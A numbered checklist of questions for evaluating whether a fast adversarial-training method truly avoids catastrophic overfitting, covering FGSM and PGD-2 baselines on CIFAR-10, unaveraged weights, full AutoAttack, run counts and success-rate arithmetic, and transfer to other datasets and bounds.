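1. Does plain FGSM collapse in the same setup? If not, there was nothing to prevent. When the *SORA* researchers trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM reached 21.91% under AutoAttack and PGD-2 reached 22.21%.
2. Are the final, unaveraged weights still robust? A good score for the best checkpoint or the weight average can hide a collapse.
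3. Does the robustness hold up under the full AutoAttack at a stated bound? PGD-10 alone can miss a collapsed network.
4. How many runs were there, and how did each one end? A method that fails 63% of the time would still succeed three times in a row in 5% of cases. For ten successes in a row, the corresponding failure rate is 26%.
5. Does the method also work at larger bounds and in longer training runs? Many methods only delay the collapse.
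6. Does it work on other datasets and larger networks without new settings? If it needs tuning each time, the tuning runs belong in its cost.
7. Is it better than multi-step training with the same weight averaging? The comparison should include PGD-2, which may give more robustness for similar computation.
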